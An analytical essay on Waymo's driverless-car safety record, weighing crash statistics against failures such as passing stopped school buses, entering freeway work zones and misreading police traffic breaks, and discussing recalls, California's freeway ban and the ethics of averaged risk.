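The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring,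 although both calculations rely on mileage that the company supplied.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a common objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The part about old cars seems wrong. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a 25.3-million-mile study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

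The point about distracted drivers is stronger, because the law requires drivers to be careful, not just average. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo can't work out their crash rate. But to match Waymo's figure, they would need to have serious crashes only a twentieth as often as the average driver, which seems unlikely.

Other companies can't make the same case because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox cars, but that count is of little use without mileage. Tesla's record is even harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating the company's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin. American crash reports don't cover the robotaxis that Chinese companies run in China.

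Raw crash counts can also make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California up to 19 November 2026. But Waymo runs most of the state's robotaxis, and the Los Angeles Times found that its crash rate per mile is falling.

### Why the average might be enough

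Most serious crashes have ordinary causes. Waymo lists speeding, alcohol and drugs, distraction and unfastened seat belts as the main factors in road deaths. A driverless car can avoid the first three without understanding people, because it keeps to the speed limit and can't be intoxicated or distracted by a phone. Unfamiliar situations are rare, so even a driverless car that handled them badly could injure far fewer people overall than human drivers do.

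Waymo also makes the stronger claim that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the challenging situations that people face. This is true of common challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. But it doesn't follow for rare ones, because a car could fail every time it met a piano rolling down the road without visibly changing the crash rate.

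The statistics are also incomplete. Both the human and Waymo figures leave out freeways, where Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles for a comparison, and any crash that a car helped to cause without being hit itself. They count only crashes, so they would not include a car driving at speed through a group of road workers and missing them all. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article about Waymo's crashes, found no incidents related to freeway construction in NHTSA's crash data for Phoenix, although the company's cars had entered work zones there six times in April.

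Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a comparison based on deaths alone to be reliable. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three people would have died at the national rate over the distance Waymo has driven. One or two more or fewer deaths would greatly change the result.

### School buses

School staff in Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses by late 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had therefore often detected the need to stop, but let the car proceed too soon.

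The report also mentions features that keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles. The software may sometimes have treated a school bus like a fire engine and moved off to clear the road. That would be a sensible rule applied to the wrong vehicle, much like Cruise's rule about pulling over.

Waymo had updated every affected car by the time it filed the recall in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

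At least one of the violations since the update had another cause, the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin. The inquiry will need to separate such human mistakes from failures of the update. It would also help to know how often human drivers break the same law.

### Closed lanes and police

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the first known cases of its cars entering work zones came five months later. The Washington Times (2026) lists the spring incidents from the recall report, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing that covers the autumn.

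| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Around Phoenix, Waymo cars pass signs about ramp closures and enter work zones six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between the cones closing a lane |
| May | Waymo stops freeway rides |
| June | It recalls 3,871 vehicles and updates their software from 16 June |
| 25 June | It resumes freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars have eight more closed-lane incidents |
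| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Waymo cars have three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California's DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of NHTSA's recall summary, dates the return to June, whereas Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates it to July. The cars may have returned a little before passengers could ride in them. The eight autumn incidents presumably include the one near Burlingame.

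Injury statistics don't include the fear felt by Elliot Slade, one of the passengers in May. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he describes construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. He told his fiancée that they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

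NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the spring incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the work zone and in other cases gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better cameras wouldn't fix the second problem, since a car may have recognised the cones but treated driving between them as better than, say, squeezing in beside a truck.

The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break after he moved to California confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because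 a police officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want anyone to pass.

This is the clearest example in the series of what Brown means by judgement. Hogan didn't know the procedure, but he knew enough about police officers to do the right thing. But the rule, not to go faster than the patrol car during a traffic break, is easy to write, and California's driver handbook already includes it. The software would only have to tell a patrol car that is holding traffic back from one parked on the shoulder, which drivers are supposed to pass.

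*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One recall deals with closed lanes and the other with junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. The second followed a crash on 8 May. A Waymo had stopped at an officer's signal, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer and the junction looked clear. The car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

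The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished updating its cars to handle hand signals on 6 November, six months after the crash. Waymo has no software fix yet for closed lanes, so its driverless cars are staying off all freeways. California will lift its ban only if Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

### Mostly familiar situations

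Very few of these situations were new. All learner drivers are taught about school buses, road works and officers directing traffic, and Waymo must have known about all three before it carried passengers. The traffic break is the least familiar, but it is routine for the highway patrol. These cases show cars failing in foreseen situations when the details differed from what the software was designed to handle, so they don't directly test the claim that cars will always fail in situations nobody has foreseen.

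Flooded roads are another such case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo might detect a flooded lane it couldn't safely cross, and slow down without stopping. According to NHTSA, an interim fix that tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated the maps was in every affected car by 20 April. CBS News reports that Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

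Several of the failures also involved a car that stopped correctly but started again too soon. This happened beside the school buses, at the junction where cross-traffic hid the officer, and in the two earlier cases in which Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman and Zoox's set off beside a fallen scooter rider. Each time, the software stopped taking account of a reason to wait that still applied. A driver with the sense of object persistence that Brown describes would assume that an officer hidden behind a bus was still there and still wanted her to wait.

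That suggests a more general fix than separate patches for buses and officers. The software could record why it stopped and move only once it had positive evidence that the reason was gone. Losing sight of an officer would not count as evidence, and neither would a passing truck blocking the view of a bus's stop arm. Like Koopman's rule about accounting for everyone nearby, this would make cars wait more.

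### What it means that the failures came back

The obvious explanation is that Waymo's fixes were too narrow. Engineers may have trained the software on the cone layouts it had mishandled in April and May, and crews may then have used different layouts in October. That would support Brown's view even though road works are familiar, because covering every variation of a familiar situation may be as hard as covering every kind of situation.

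The number of incidents doesn't establish this, however, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed safely. There were 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. But Waymo added freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September, and its fleet grew by about a sixth between the June and November recalls, so its cars may have passed more closures in the autumn. If they passed three times as many, the rate of failure fell by about 70%, but if they passed the same number, the fix did almost nothing.

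People may also have been looking harder for failures. After a recall, police and road crews know what to report, and the company searches its own logs more closely. This could make a declining problem appear steady. The spring total could also have been too low, in which case the fix worked better than it appears.

The fix was not good enough for the DMV, which said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. That seems reasonable. When a company tells a regulator it has solved a problem and the problem returns, the regulator has less reason to be patient, whether or not incidents have become less frequent.

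### Whether fewer injuries justify the remaining ones

A defender of averages can compare the harm from these failures with the crashes the cars avoid. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, they had roughly 20 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. The 24 closed-lane incidents apparently injured nobody, but that record is consistent with a chance of serious injury as high as 12% per incident. At that rate, 24 incidents would lead to about three serious crashes on average, still far fewer than the roughly 20 avoided.

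This is a good argument against taking all the cars off the road. But the 20 avoided crashes were on surface streets and the incursions were on freeways, so the comparison doesn't show that it was right to let the cars onto freeways. California banned robotaxis only from freeways, which removes a danger that Waymo hasn't measured while keeping the measured benefit on surface streets.

The ban may also cause injuries, because passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are much safer there too, some of those passengers will suffer injuries they would have avoided in a robotaxi. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. This would be a serious objection to the ban if Waymo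 had a freeway record to compare with that of human drivers, but without one nobody can say whether the ban prevents injuries or causes them.

An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that we can justify a risky policy to each person if it was in that person's interest beforehand, even if it was certain to harm somebody. A vaccine that protects everyone but kills one unknown child in a million can pass this test. Robotaxis seem to pass it for pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk falls along with everyone else's.

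Robotaxis could make a city safer on average and still leave road workers worse off. Suppose a worker's yearly chance of being seriously injured by a vehicle is 100 in a million off duty and 300 in a million at work, and robotaxis then replace a tenth of the traffic. Her off-duty risk falls to about 90. If robotaxis are five times as likely as human drivers to enter a closed lane and hit someone, her risk at work rises to 420, and her total risk goes up. If they are half as likely, her risk at work falls to 285, and she is safer both on and off duty. These numbers are invented, but they show that the moral question partly depends on how often robotaxis hit road workers compared with human drivers, who hit them too. Nobody has published that comparison, and the software might well be better.

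Some people would object even if robotaxis reduced the risk for every group. They think a person injured by a robotaxi has a special complaint if any ordinary driver would have avoided her, and that the lives robotaxis save elsewhere don't answer it. This objection has some merit, but it can't settle the question. If a city banned robotaxis, a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver could make the same complaint, since a robotaxi would have avoided him. His complaint gets less attention because nobody can identify him in advance or prove afterwards that a robotaxi would have replaced the drunk driver's car.

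The complaint is much stronger when the company knew about the fault. Airbags are a useful precedent because, by official American estimates, frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, but they also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, including children who would otherwise have survived. Few people concluded that the country should give up airbags. Regulators responded to the deaths by letting carmakers fit less forceful airbags and later requiring systems that reduce the danger to children and small adults. The good average justified keeping airbags, but manufacturers still had a duty to fix the fault that caused the deaths.

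Koopman's criticism of safety dashboards therefore makes sense. According to Infobae, he says they can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo partly agrees, explaining that its crash comparison doesn't establish what level of safety is reasonable and that its safety case addresses that question.

### One mistake in thousands of cars

A driverless fleet and human drivers can have the same average failure rate and still present very different dangers. When a tired driver misses a row of cones, the driver behind will probably see them. But on 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones, presumably because the same software made the same mistake each time.

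Suppose 1,000 cars pass a closed lane, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of entering it. On average, one car enters. If the cars have human drivers who make mistakes independently, the chance that ten or more enter is about one in nine million. If the cars all run the same software, and it either handles the layout correctly every time or fails every time, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that every car enters. The average is still one, but a road crew is more likely to survive one car entering the lane than many.

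Shared mistakes also make the crash statistics less certain than they appear. The range of 85% to 99% for serious crashes assumes that crashes happen independently, so it doesn't account for the risk that one bad update or one citywide emergency could cause more serious crashes in a day than the fleet has had in its history.

Responsibility also differs, since most people will forgive a driver who honestly misjudges a closure, but Waymo's engineers had time to prepare for closures and, after April, had examples. The argument that a recall can correct a whole fleet at once holds only if the corrections work, so each failure that returns after an update weakens it.

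### What data would settle the facts

Much of this dispute continues because companies publish their cars' failures but not how many chances the cars had to fail. Waymo could report how many active freeway closures, stopped school buses and officers directing traffic its cars met, and how many times they failed in each group, before and after each software fix. Suppose its cars had broken the law at 1 in 200 stopped school buses before an update. To show with 95% confidence that the update had cut this rate to 1 in 1,000 or less, Waymo would need about 3,000 stops in a row without a violation. A large fleet could probably collect that many in a school year.

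Human drivers need to be measured in the same way. Cameras on school buses already record who passes illegally, and could also count the drivers who stop. Road crews could put cameras at closures and record how many human drivers enter them, how fast they are going and how close they come to workers. Speed and distance matter because entering an empty lane closed overnight is much less dangerous than entering one with people in it, and a count of incursions would not show the difference.

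Waymo would have to publish its freeway mileage and crashes separately and compare them with human driving on the same roads. Regulators could require every company to report mileage, which IIHS needs to calculate crash rates for Tesla or Zoox. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial substitute by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, which doesn't require mileage. This method could reveal that a company had an unusually large share of its crashes in work zones, but not that it crashed twice as often as other companies in every setting.
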